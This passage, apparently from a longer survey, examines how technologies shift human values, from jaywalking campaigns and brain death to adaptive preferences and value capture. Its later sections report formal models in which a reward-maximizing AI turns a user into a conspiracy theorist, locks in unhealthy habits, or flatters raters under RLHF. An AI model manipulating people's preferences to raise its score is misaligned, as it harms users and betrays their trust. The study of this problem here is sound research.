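### The motor car and the street

In 1910, Americans generally thought city streets were for everyone. People walked where they liked, children played and traders sold from carts. When cars began killing pedestrians in large numbers, newspapers and judges tended to blame the drivers. By 1930, Americans generally thought streets were for motor traffic and that a pedestrian who stepped out in the wrong place was at fault.

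Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) traces this change and names many of the people who worked for it. In 1923, some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Local car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The car industry organized across the country in response to the threat.

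Motoring clubs then promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", meaning an ignorant person from the country. They recruited Boy Scouts to hand out cards telling pedestrians that they were crossing the street wrongly. The car manufacturers' association offered to turn the accident facts that reporters sent in into finished newspaper articles for free, and these often blamed the pedestrian. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and a model ordinance sponsored by the federal Department of Commerce soon spread similar rules to other cities.

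Norton's history is strong evidence against the idea that the car produced the modern street by itself. It also resembles Winner's account of firms that protect their plans by shaping politics and promoting needs. It provides less evidence about whether pedestrians changed their minds. Some may have come to think that the street belonged to cars, while others wanted it back but kept to the pavement for fear of a fine or a collision.

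A rival explanation is that pedestrians became drivers. The number of registered cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929. People who bought cars had a new reason to want clear roads, whether or not they had heard of a motoring club. Norton's evidence can't rule this explanation out, because it can't separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of owning a car. The explanation is also compatible with reverse adaptation, since the new owners' idea of a good street changed to suit their cars.

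Britain offers a rough comparison. It never made jaywalking a general offence, yet cars took over its streets too. Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg reported in *One False Move* (1990) that 80% of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, and only 9% in 1990. Parents gave traffic as a main reason. Cars apparently didn't need the jaywalking campaign to take over the streets, and fast, heavy vehicles probably have a similar effect in any country. But parents may have wanted the same thing as before, for their children to arrive safely.

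In the 1970s, Dutch campaigners with the slogan "Stop the Child Murder" demanded safer roads. The Dutch kept their cars, but the authorities built cycle paths and residential streets where cars had to move at walking pace. Decades of heavy traffic had not destroyed the older idea of what a street was for, or at least had not stopped people from reviving it.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

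Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors declared people dead when their hearts and breathing had stopped for good. Nobody needed to ask which organ mattered most, because when one failed the others soon followed. During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen kept patients alive by having air pumped into their lungs through a tube, and hospitals soon used machines to do this. The machines saved many lives. They also kept blood circulating in some patients whose brains had been destroyed, and doctors did not know whether those patients were alive.

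In 1968 a committee at Harvard, under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors should treat such patients as dead. The patient had to be completely unresponsive, without movement or reflexes, and unable to breathe when taken briefly off the machine. The committee recommended a flat reading of the brain's electrical activity as confirmation. It also told doctors to repeat the tests a day later and to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. Kansas wrote a version of the idea into law in 1970, and most American states eventually followed.

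Before the change, doctors had to keep treating a patient whose heart was beating and could not remove the heart for someone else. Afterward, they could stop the ventilator or, with permission, take the organs. The definition of death had changed, but the deeper value stayed much the same, since almost everyone still thought it wrong to kill one patient to save another.

Historians disagree about why the committee proposed a new definition of death. Its report cited the burden of hopeless cases on patients, families and hospitals, and the controversy that the old definition could cause over obtaining organs for transplants. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier. David Rothman found that the dean of Harvard's medical school had objected to an earlier draft because it suggested that the committee wanted to redefine death to get more organs.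 Gary Belkin, in *Death before Dying* (2014), argued that Beecher's committee cared mainly about when to stop treating people in irreversible comas. Both explanations are still credible, and either the need for organs or the question of when to stop treatment could have been enough to prompt the change.

Ventilators created cases that the old definition of death could not settle, and doctors, lawmakers and the public settled them differently in different places. Japan had the same machines, but a disputed heart transplant in 1968 made many people distrust the surgeons. Japanese law did not permit transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997, and at first it required the donor's written consent as well as the family's agreement.

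Philosophers call this kind of development techno-moral change. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink argue in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009) that people usually judge a future technology by today's morals and forget that the technology may alter those morals. People rarely notice their moral habits until a new device makes them hard to apply. They then have to argue about what they had taken for granted, and may adopt different rules. This process overlaps with reverse adaptation, but it can include open argument, which Winner's speed-readers never had.

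Critics of the brain-based definition of death, including the neurologist Alan Shewmon, showed that some brain-dead bodies could survive for months or even years with support, which contradicted the standard claim that a body quickly falls apart without a working brain. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, reviewed these objections in 2008. Most of its members still accepted the definition, though the Council replaced the old argument for it with a new one. For those members, at least, this looks like a genuine change of mind, because they knew how the idea had arisen, including its connection with transplants, and still endorsed it.

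It is less clear what the public has endorsed. Siminoff, Burant and Youngner surveyed 1,351 people in Ohio for *Death and Organ Procurement* (2004). Nearly all had heard of brain death, but only about a third thought a brain-dead person was legally dead. Many people may support organ donation without accepting the definition of death that makes it possible.

### Who steers a change that AI brings about

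The statement "AI changes our values" leaves out the people who made the relevant choices. Winner divides these into choices about whether to adopt a technology and choices about its design. For a chatbot, people decided to train it on users' ratings, chose its default tone, and set a flat monthly fee, so the tenth question of the evening costs nothing extra. The woman who stopped ringing her friend was responding to all of these decisions. If the company had charged for each question or made frankness the default, she might have wanted something else.

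Naming the decisions also lets researchers compare products that differ in them. If users of an agreeable chatbot come to want agreement and users of a franker one do not, the chatbot's agreeable default is a better explanation for the change than AI in general. If both groups change in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something the products share, such as answering at any hour.

It may still be hard for any one company to choose differently. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can make the overall direction of technology look fixed even though everyone involved makes real choices. A company that makes its chatbot franker may lose customers to one that doesn't. In that case, naming the person who set the default tone doesn't fully explain it, because a replacement would probably have set it the same way.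 A full explanation would also have to include the competitors, the investors and the users who preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

Determinism can become partly true because people believe it. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable and treats that belief as a political problem. A school that thinks pupils will inevitably use chatbots for essays has little reason to ask whether it wants them to.

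Evidence that someone steered a change does not show that the change didn't happen, though some people make the opposite mistake and treat it as a refutation. The street did change, even though Norton's motoring clubs steered the change. Similarly, if a company's internal documents showed that it had designed a chatbot to make people impatient with their friends, this would count against determinism, but it would hardly show that their impatience was imaginary. In a later essay that Zachary quotes, Winner made the related complaint that the sociologists' ideas were useful for reconstructing past choices but "seem distinctly impotent" for matters that people have to decide now.

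### Why case histories cannot settle the question

Historians choose cases like these because people's goals seem to have shifted, which makes such shifts look more common than they are. In 1970 the American company AT&T began selling the Picturephone, which let callers see each other, and its managers expected it to become a large business. It attracted only a few hundred subscribers. Most people still wanted to talk on the telephone without being seen, so their goals did not shift to fit the new technology. Historians of changing values have little reason to mention the Picturephone, but anyone estimating how often reverse adaptation happens would have to count it.

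There is also no proper comparison group. Britain and the Netherlands are useful comparisons for the car, and Japan for brain death, but these countries differ from the United States in many other ways. Dutch cities were compact and full of bicycles before the campaigns of the 1970s, which may be why the campaigns succeeded.

The surviving records mostly describe what organized groups wanted. Motoring clubs kept minutes and soap makers bought advertisements, but few people wrote down how clean they thought a shirt had to be. Historians usually have to infer what people wanted from what they did, a weakness the time diaries share.

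Hindsight is a further difficulty, because the people who judge these changes grew up after them. Nordmann observes that people debate whether to accept or ban new technologies while taking a world of cars and power plants as given. Someone who has always lived with traffic may look at a 1910 photograph of children playing between carts in the street and see mainly a danger to the children. A pedestrian from 1910 who saw the same street today might object that people on foot had lost it to cars.

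## How drift could be told from a genuine change of mind

People who grew up with a technology may be poor judges of whether it improved their goals, but people who knew only the world before it have no experience of living with it. Philosophers have looked for a fairer standard, mostly in arguments about poverty, oppression and addiction. Every proposed standard faces a serious objection, but the proposals suggest tests that researchers could apply to AI.

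### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without learning anything about how they taste. Elster thought that such a preference was not autonomous, and that the fox's lack of desire for the grapes couldn't justify keeping them from him.

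Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and can no longer perform. She decides to teach, works at finding it interesting, and after two years would rather teach than play. She has also come to want what she can get, but she changed her preference on purpose, and Elster saw nothing wrong with that.

It is hard to say exactly what separates the violinist from the fox. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three versions of the distinction in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster calls the fox's change purely causal, but the violinist's change has causes too. He says that the fox changes unconsciously, but people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and this hardly threatens their autonomy. Finally, he says that a drive shapes the fox's preference, while the violinist is guided by a preference about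 what to prefer, but Colburn replies that such preferences can also work unconsciously.

Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is "necessarily unaware" of what explains them. If the fox admitted that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. But the violinist can still love teaching even if she knows exactly why she came to love it.

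Knowing the cause of a preference doesn't always free someone from it, however. A smoker may know that advertising and nicotine made him want cigarettes, and still want them while wishing he didn't. The influence is no longer covert, but few people would call his craving a genuine change of mind. A researcher who tells people why their preferences changed therefore has to ask both whether they still have the preference and whether they accept it.

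The fox is also an imperfect model for AI, which usually gives people a new option without removing the old one. The woman who stopped ringing her friend could still have rung her any evening. She changed because the chatbot took less effort, and she may not have noticed that effort was a factor.

She may not notice that she has changed. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that people sometimes adapt by changing what their reasons mean. The woman would have said two years ago that she wanted good advice, and she still says so. But by "good" she used to mean frank, and now she means quick and agreeable. A survey asking how much she valued good advice would show no change.

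### When people settle for less

The economist Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting hardship lower their hopes to what seems possible and then say they are content. He cited a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers and 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows in India were generally worse off.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments should look at what people are actually able to do and be, which they call capabilities, and not only at how satisfied people say they are. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including health, practical reason and relationships with others. Critics usually object that whoever writes such a list may impose their own idea of a good life. Nussbaum replies that people need not use a capability they have, just as someone with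 plenty of food may choose to fast. This makes her standard less paternalistic, but also less useful here, because a woman who can still ring her friend but doesn't has lost nothing on the list.

Other philosophers think adapting is often rational. A boy who is far too short for professional basketball, for example, does well to lose interest in it. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that the test is whether the person would endorse the adaptive preference on reflection. He admitted that it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. It has to be more than a moment's thought, since almost anyone can endorse a preference that quickly, but it can't require considering every relevant fact, since nobody could do that.

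Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that people who accept bad conditions have lost the ability to choose. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband and sons may do so to gain security in a household where she has little power, and may not believe that she deserves less. Khader criticizes only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better ones. Her approach requires some agreement about what flourishing is, which is easier to reach about hunger than about whether people need friends who disagree with them.

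### Whether endorsement is enough

Bruckner's test builds on a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their desires. One addict wants the drug and wishes he didn't, while another is glad to want it. According to the theory that grew out of this paper, people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse.

Colburn repeats an objection by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. In her example, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and is ashamed of not wanting to. By the theory's standard, she should side with her shame and suppress her reluctance. But her upbringing produced the shame, and her reluctance may be more independent. Similarly, a chatbot user who feels guilty about missing her friend might have more reason to trust her longing than her guilt.

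A harder objection is that a person who has already changed will usually endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran include endorsement among their conditions for an acceptable AI system, which they write as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the system, and θ_T is what the person prefers at the end. D measures how much the person, judging by θ_T, would rather the interaction had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the condition allows. A system can meet this condition by treating the person well or by altering θ_T until the person is content with whatever happened. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including a limit on how far a system may move people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

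Asking the person's earlier self does not solve the problem, because if that self had the final say, nobody could ever acquire a value they didn't already understand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire is delighted to be one, but human beings can't know beforehand what it is like, and becoming one would change what they care about. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a child, have the same structure. Most changes connected with AI are less extreme, since people can try a chatbot for a week and stop. But a year of small steps could change someone's values a great deal without their ever facing a choice as clear as whether to become a vampire.

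Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, tries to avoid choosing between the two selves by judging how a change comes about. She argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She describes a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening until he loves it, and a woman who comes to love jazz because a cult works on her with drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up loving jazz, so the objection to the cult can't be that she loves it. Ammann thinks the difference is largely how far each person directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it.

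She admits that this leaves unclear cases, such as someone who is indifferent to jazz until a run of video recommendations leaves them obsessed with it. Being able to stop also means little if the process removes the wish to stop. For example, nobody prevented the woman with the chatbot from closing the app.

*AI models inherently alter "human values"* denies that there is a firm line between drift and a genuine change of mind. Its example is Gail, a hypothetical YouTube viewer who has a casual interest in archery and likes ukulele covers. Three months later, Gail is training for an archery tournament and finds the ukulele grating. A system that kept serving Gail's original interests would now be useless to Gail, and even random videos would have changed what Gail liked. This is a good argument against trying to keep people's values untouched, but it does not show that every influence is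 equally acceptable. Everyone learns from other people, and we can still distinguish a teacher's influence from a cult's.

The hardest objection has a partial answer, because a change rarely reaches everything a person cares about. The woman may have come to prefer agreeable answers while still valuing honesty and disliking flattery. If she learned that training on ratings can favour agreeable replies, she could judge her new preference by those older values. Her endorsement counts for less as the change spreads to the standards she would judge it by. If she no longer cared about honesty either, telling her the cause would make no difference. Only an outside standard such as Nussbaum's could then support an objection to the change, and applying it would mean overruling her.

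### Value capture and the reverse alignment problem

*Value Capture (Nguyen, 2024)* describes value capture in three stages. A person begins with a value that is rich, subtle or still forming, such as wanting to be healthy. The person then enters a setting that offers a simple, explicit version of the value, often a number. Finally, this version comes to dominate the person's decisions in that area, without the person adapting it. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with their friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. He guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

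Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News and World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings, American applicants often read about each school's mission, visited, and thought about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterward, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools also gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because they lost applicants and donations when they fell in the rankings.

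The schools and the applicants may have changed for different reasons. An administrator could still believe in the old mission while trying to raise the school's ranking to keep it open. Nguyen treats this as a possible case of bad incentives, and sees capture more clearly in the applicants. Some applicants were also responding to incentives, since employers read the rankings too. If employers stopped reading them, those applicants would presumably stop caring about the rankings, while applicants whose values the ranking had captured would still want the top school.

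A person can use a number without being captured by it. She might count steps for three months, ask whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. But people can also come to judge things by a number without changing how they describe their values, which Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say all his life that he cares about truth, yet judge each of his papers by its citation count. A test that relied on asking him what he valued would not detect this.

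Nguyen thinks value capture is still a problem when people consent to it, as they often do when they buy a Fitbit hoping that it will take charge of them. He objects to people taking on values from outside without adjusting them. He accepts that values can come from other people, since a friend may teach someone to love jazz. People find out whether a goal suits them by living with it, and then they adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to master ever harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He was happier once he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully. Institutions need measures that stay the same for everyone, so a person who adopts one can't adjust it in this way. Nguyen allows that adopting such a measure is sometimes worthwhile. A person whose values have been captured can also endorse them wholeheartedly, so endorsement would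 not reveal the capture.

*The message hidden within the pattern* (*AI & Society*, 2026) builds a "reverse alignment problem" on this account. It argues that AI systems and human values can come to agree in two ways. Developers can make the systems fit the values, which is notoriously difficult, or people's values can become simpler and so easier to satisfy. The second process is a loop in which developers reduce a rich value to a proxy that a machine can measure and maximize, people absorb the proxy from the systems around them, and the systems then fit people better because their values are simpler. According to the paper, this is already happening.

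This is close to Winner's idea, with a mechanism added. Each step needs its own evidence, and the first is much easier to show than the second. One of the paper's examples is emotion recognition software, which sorts people's feelings into categories it can detect and track. The software plainly simplifies feelings, which is the first step. The second step requires people to start understanding their own feelings through those categories, and the software's existence doesn't establish that they do.

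Chatbots also fit Nguyen's account less neatly than Fitbits do. A user never sees the reward model's score for an answer, so she can't adopt it as her goal. A chatbot also adapts to each user, whereas a step count is the same measure for everyone. The developer is the more obvious candidate for capture, since he sees approval ratings every day and may start treating them as the whole of what users need. Users could still absorb a simplified value from the answers by coming to think that good advice sounds like them. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says capture can happen near "a technology or an institution", which leaves room for such a case, although including it extends his theory beyond its best evidence, which concerns published numbers.

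### Adapting on purpose

Some researchers think people should adapt to AI, provided they do so deliberately. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and argued that alignment should include helping people understand, criticize, work with and adjust to AI, as well as fitting AI to people. Much of this concerns skill. A nurse who learns when a diagnostic system tends to be wrong has adapted to it without changing what she wants for her patients. But Shen and colleagues also list the adaptiveness of preferences among the reasons why preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want.

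*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) uses "reverse alignment" for a goal, the deliberate redesign of institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. This is almost the opposite of the phrase's meaning in the *AI & Society* paper. Weyl, Evans and White compare the redesign to the reforms that followed industrialization in the United States, such as antitrust enforcement and independent regulators. Reformers wanted to protect old aims, such as self-government, from new concentrations of power, and their reforms didn't require people to lower their expectations.

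The line is less clear in RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, an account of an event where several contributors presented the idea. One of them, Galen Hines-Pierce, argued that institutions take the shape of the dominant technology of their time, and that today's have yet to catch up with neural networks. The account concludes that, if so, AI already shows what shape institutions should take. That might be good engineering, but Winner's system managers reasoned the same way, starting from the means and asking what should fit them. A persistent minority at the event wanted ways of organizing that didn't depend on advanced computing.

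Debating a change openly before it happens helps, because people can object while objecting is still useful, and they know afterward how the change came about. Some people accepted the brain-based definition of death in this way. But openness mainly benefits those who take part. Weyl and colleagues praise India's digital identity system for bringing banking to hundreds of millions of people, but they also report that failed identity checks denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. The government chose the system publicly, but the people denied this support did not make that choice.

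Choice is also an imperfect test. If Nguyen is right, a person can freely choose a value that fits her badly, so an open process is good evidence that a change was genuine, but not proof. A hidden process doesn't prove drift either, since people pick up many good habits without noticing.

### Five tests

Records of what people choose are not enough to tell drift from a genuine change of mind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same in the data whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists can try to correct for this by asking what the person would choose with full information, but they then have to decide what counts as full information, and they can't work that out from the choices.

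A researcher who finds that people increasingly prefer AI to a human alternative has at least four possible explanations. The change could be drift. It could be learning, if people have found out that AI is better than they thought. It could be constrained choice, if people want the same things as before but the human alternative has become expensive or hard to get. Or it could be noise, because people often answer the same question differently from one week to the next, even about moral matters. The five tests below combine ideas from the literature and are not an established instrument. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

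| Test | Drift | Learning | Constrained choice | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison:** do people without AI change too? | They change less | They change less, if the lesson came from using AI | They change less, if they kept the old option | Both groups vary alike |
| **Direction:** does the change follow what AI does well? | Yes, and it moves when AI's abilities move | Often, but it can also turn against AI | It follows price and availability | No steady direction |
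| **Restoration:** does it reverse when the old option returns? | Slowly, partly or not at all | Mostly not | Quickly | No more than by chance |
| **Disclosure:** does it survive knowledge of its cause? | People reject it, or wish they could | People still accept it | Yes, since people already knew why they chose | No steady effect |
| **Satisfaction:** does liking keep up with wanting? | Wanting may outrun liking | Liking keeps up | People use AI but like the old option more | No lasting gap |

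The comparison test has the firmest basis because it works the way any controlled experiment does. Kanwal and Tran use it in their limit on influence, which measures how far people's preferences move under an AI system compared with a baseline. They note that the right baseline varies. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils want. The test becomes weaker as AI spreads, because people who don't use it still live among people who do. If the whole country grows impatient with slow replies, comparing users with non-users there won't reveal the change.

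The direction test is an inference from Winner's definition, in which ends move toward the available means. If a chatbot is good at quick reassurance and bad at remembering last month's conversation, drift should make people care more about reassurance and less about being remembered. When a new version remembers better, they should start to care about being remembered again. But sensible people also want more of whatever has improved, so this test can show that AI caused a change without showing that anything is wrong with the change.

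The restoration test comes from Elster and Khader. Elster thought reversibility could help separate adaptation from learning, because people don't forget what they have learned when an old option comes back. Khader's best cases are people who would want more if their conditions improved. But a quick reversal could mean either that people wanted the old option all along or that they had adapted and then adapted back. A failure to reverse is just as unclear, because the woman might return to her friend and find that the friend, after a year of silence, has less patience with her. Winner's exercise of giving up a technology for a month is a rough version of this test.

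The disclosure test follows from Colburn's idea of covert influence and from the definition of drift. Its result depends heavily on what the researcher tells people. An alarming account of how companies train chatbots might turn people against a preference they had good reason to hold, while a dull one might not move people whose preferences have drifted. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the same account to people whose preferences have not changed and measuring how far it moves them. They still can't rule out that people accept the change because it has also altered the standards they use to judge it.

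The satisfaction test draws on Nguyen's view that people discover through experience whether a goal suits them. It also draws on the psychological distinction between wanting and liking, which researchers have begun to measure in trials with chatbots. Someone who opens an app more often but enjoys it less is a plausible case of drift. But liking can also adapt, as Sen's example of the widows suggests. Some worthwhile things are also unpleasant, and a pupil may want a strict tutor without enjoying the lessons.

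### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers randomly give an AI tutor to half of a large group of schools. At the start, 70% of pupils in both halves say they would rather get help from a human tutor than an AI one. A year later, the figure is 55% in the schools with the AI tutor and 65% in the others.

The preference for human tutors has fallen by 15 points in the schools with AI and by 5 points elsewhere. The comparison test subtracts one fall from the other:

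(70 − 55) − (70 − 65) = 10

Unless the difference is due to chance, AI tutors in school therefore account for 10 points of the fall. The other 5 points could come from anything that affected all the schools. Some of those 5 points may also be due to AI, since many pupils probably use chatbots at home. The true effect of AI may then be larger than 10 points.

Chance is a serious concern even with many pupils. If the researchers question 1,000 different pupils in each half each time, the usual margin of error on the 10-point estimate is about six points either way. The actual margin would be wider because pupils in the same school influence one another.

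The researchers next check whether the shift follows what the AI tutor does well. Suppose the AI tutor is good at algebra and poor at essays, and pupils have turned away from human tutors mainly for algebra. An update then improves its help with essays, and over the following term pupils turn away from human tutors for essays too. This makes it more likely that the AI tutor caused the shift, but pupils who had noticed which tutor was better would behave the same way.

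Schools with AI had cut their human tutoring, and pupils there had to wait three weeks for an appointment. When the researchers offer free, prompt human tutoring in every school, the preference for human tutors rises from 55% to 61% in the schools with AI and stays at 65% in the others, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. The 6-point rise probably comes from pupils who had wanted a human tutor all along but didn't want to wait, though some may have adapted to the AI tutor and then adapted back.

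The last 4 points are too few to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. To cut the margin of error to 2 points, the researchers would need nearly 9,000 pupils in each half each time. If larger samples still showed the 4 points, they could reflect either drift or learning. The researchers could ask whether pupils enjoy their sessions as much as they did at first, but a pupil who has learned to value hard practice might enjoy them less.

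The last test is disclosure. Suppose the company adjusted its tutor until pupils rated its sessions highly, and this made it quicker to praise and slower to correct. The researchers explain this to pupils in every school. If the preference for human tutors then rises by 4 points more in the schools with AI than in the others, the remaining shift was probably drift. If it doesn't, pupils may say that they had noticed the flattery, and that they like being able to ask about fractions for the fifth time without embarrassment. That would be a good reason for a pupil who has had both kinds of tutor, but a pupil who has learned from an AI tutor since the age of six might give it without ever finding out how patient a human tutor can be.

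## Formal models of AI that changes what people want

A company's product could change what its users want without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this would happen. Many concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different courses of action and training strengthens the ones that earn the highest total score. If the score depends on how pleased people are, a system can raise it by serving them better or by making them easier to please.

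### Rewards that change with the person

The usual model for such a system is a Markov decision process. It lists the situations that can arise, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change with the person. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

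M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. T gives the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the action. R_θ is the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give to a step. The same person may score the same step differently at different times, so somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring.

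In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and his old self if it didn't. His scores are as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's old self** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers have the system maximize real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step in whatever state of mind he is in at that step. Leaving him alone for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step, while he still dislikes them, and earns 100 at every later one:

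−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields a total of 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the difference keeps growing with more steps. So a system that plans more than two steps ahead always turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, which exists when every highest-scoring policy makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. They also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and a permanent change. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the best policy over a long enough period always includes the change, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss.

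Even if the scores are right, concluding from their sum that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can make that comparison. Each Bob could also change his score to outweigh the other's. If Bob's old self learned that −100 was too small to protect him, he could say −1,000, and the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own score.

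### Making people easier to please

Bob's story is about influence in general, since nothing in it makes conspiracy theories easier to supply than anything else. Another example from Carroll and colleagues is much closer to reverse adaptation. In the video game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. At first the person likes only delivering plates, and gets a bonus point for each one. The researchers assume that people come to like whatever job they do, so each onion the person delivers moves them half the remaining way to liking only onion delivery.

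A person can earn one bonus point per soup if they like plates and three if they like onions, so a robot that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions instead. The person ends up wanting the most plentiful job in the kitchen, much as Winner described. A chatbot can supply any number of quick, agreeable answers, so a developer who maximizes approval has a similar incentive to prefer users who like them.

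### When a system serves the original preferences

An obvious precaution is to score the system only by the person's initial preferences, in which case it leaves Bob alone. But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developer first asks what he wants. The system then keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest for some unrelated reason, it draws him back in. Asking him again each year may not help, because by then he will say he likes what he is getting.

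Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those habits when he might otherwise have begun to question them. Similarly, a robot that served the *Overcooked* player's initial preference for plates would try to stop them from ever delivering an onion, even when an onion would raise the team's score.

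Serving a person's original preferences can also change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The last, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It then picks one of the permitted policies such that no other is better for every version of the person.

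| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person at each step | It rewards turning people into higher scorers |
| **Final reward** | The person at the end | It ignores every earlier objection, and converts Bob even in a single step |
| **Initial reward** | The person at the start | It locks preferences in, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
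| **Natural shifts reward** | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes the poet |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | It may leave the system nothing useful to do |
| **Myopic reward** | The person now, one step ahead | It misses long-term harm and limits what the system can do |
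| **Privileged reward** | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and the system can still push people away from that version |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They think reinforcement learning from human feedback most resembles the final-reward objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters annotators or hides an inconvenient fact may have won them over by the time they rate it.

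The failures mostly come from the same dilemma. Objectives that use the preferences of the person's later self reward the system for shaping that self, but forbidding influence would also rule out a good teacher. A pupil who hates fractions might give a patient tutor a low score in September and a high one in June. ParetoUD would rule out the tutor because of the September score. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so in practice the test would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is its main weakness. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

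### Why the same numbers fit manipulation and growth

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she feels energetic and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the steps that lead from one state of mind to the other. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike, so if the right answers differ, no such rule can get both right, whichever of the eight objectives it uses.

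In practice, such numbers come from people's choices and ratings, so collecting more ratings would not solve the problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral preferences that shift over time, concludes that researchers also need data on people's reasoning.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on leaving out facts that might distinguish the cases. Bob has presumably acquired false beliefs and Diana has not, and Diana might still welcome the nudges after learning exactly how the trainer worked. The philosophical criteria for a genuine change of mind rely on such facts, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that a developer could collect all the relevant ones for every situation in which a general-purpose system is used. Even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have been right to want an evening on the couch.

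### How preferences can shift without a plan

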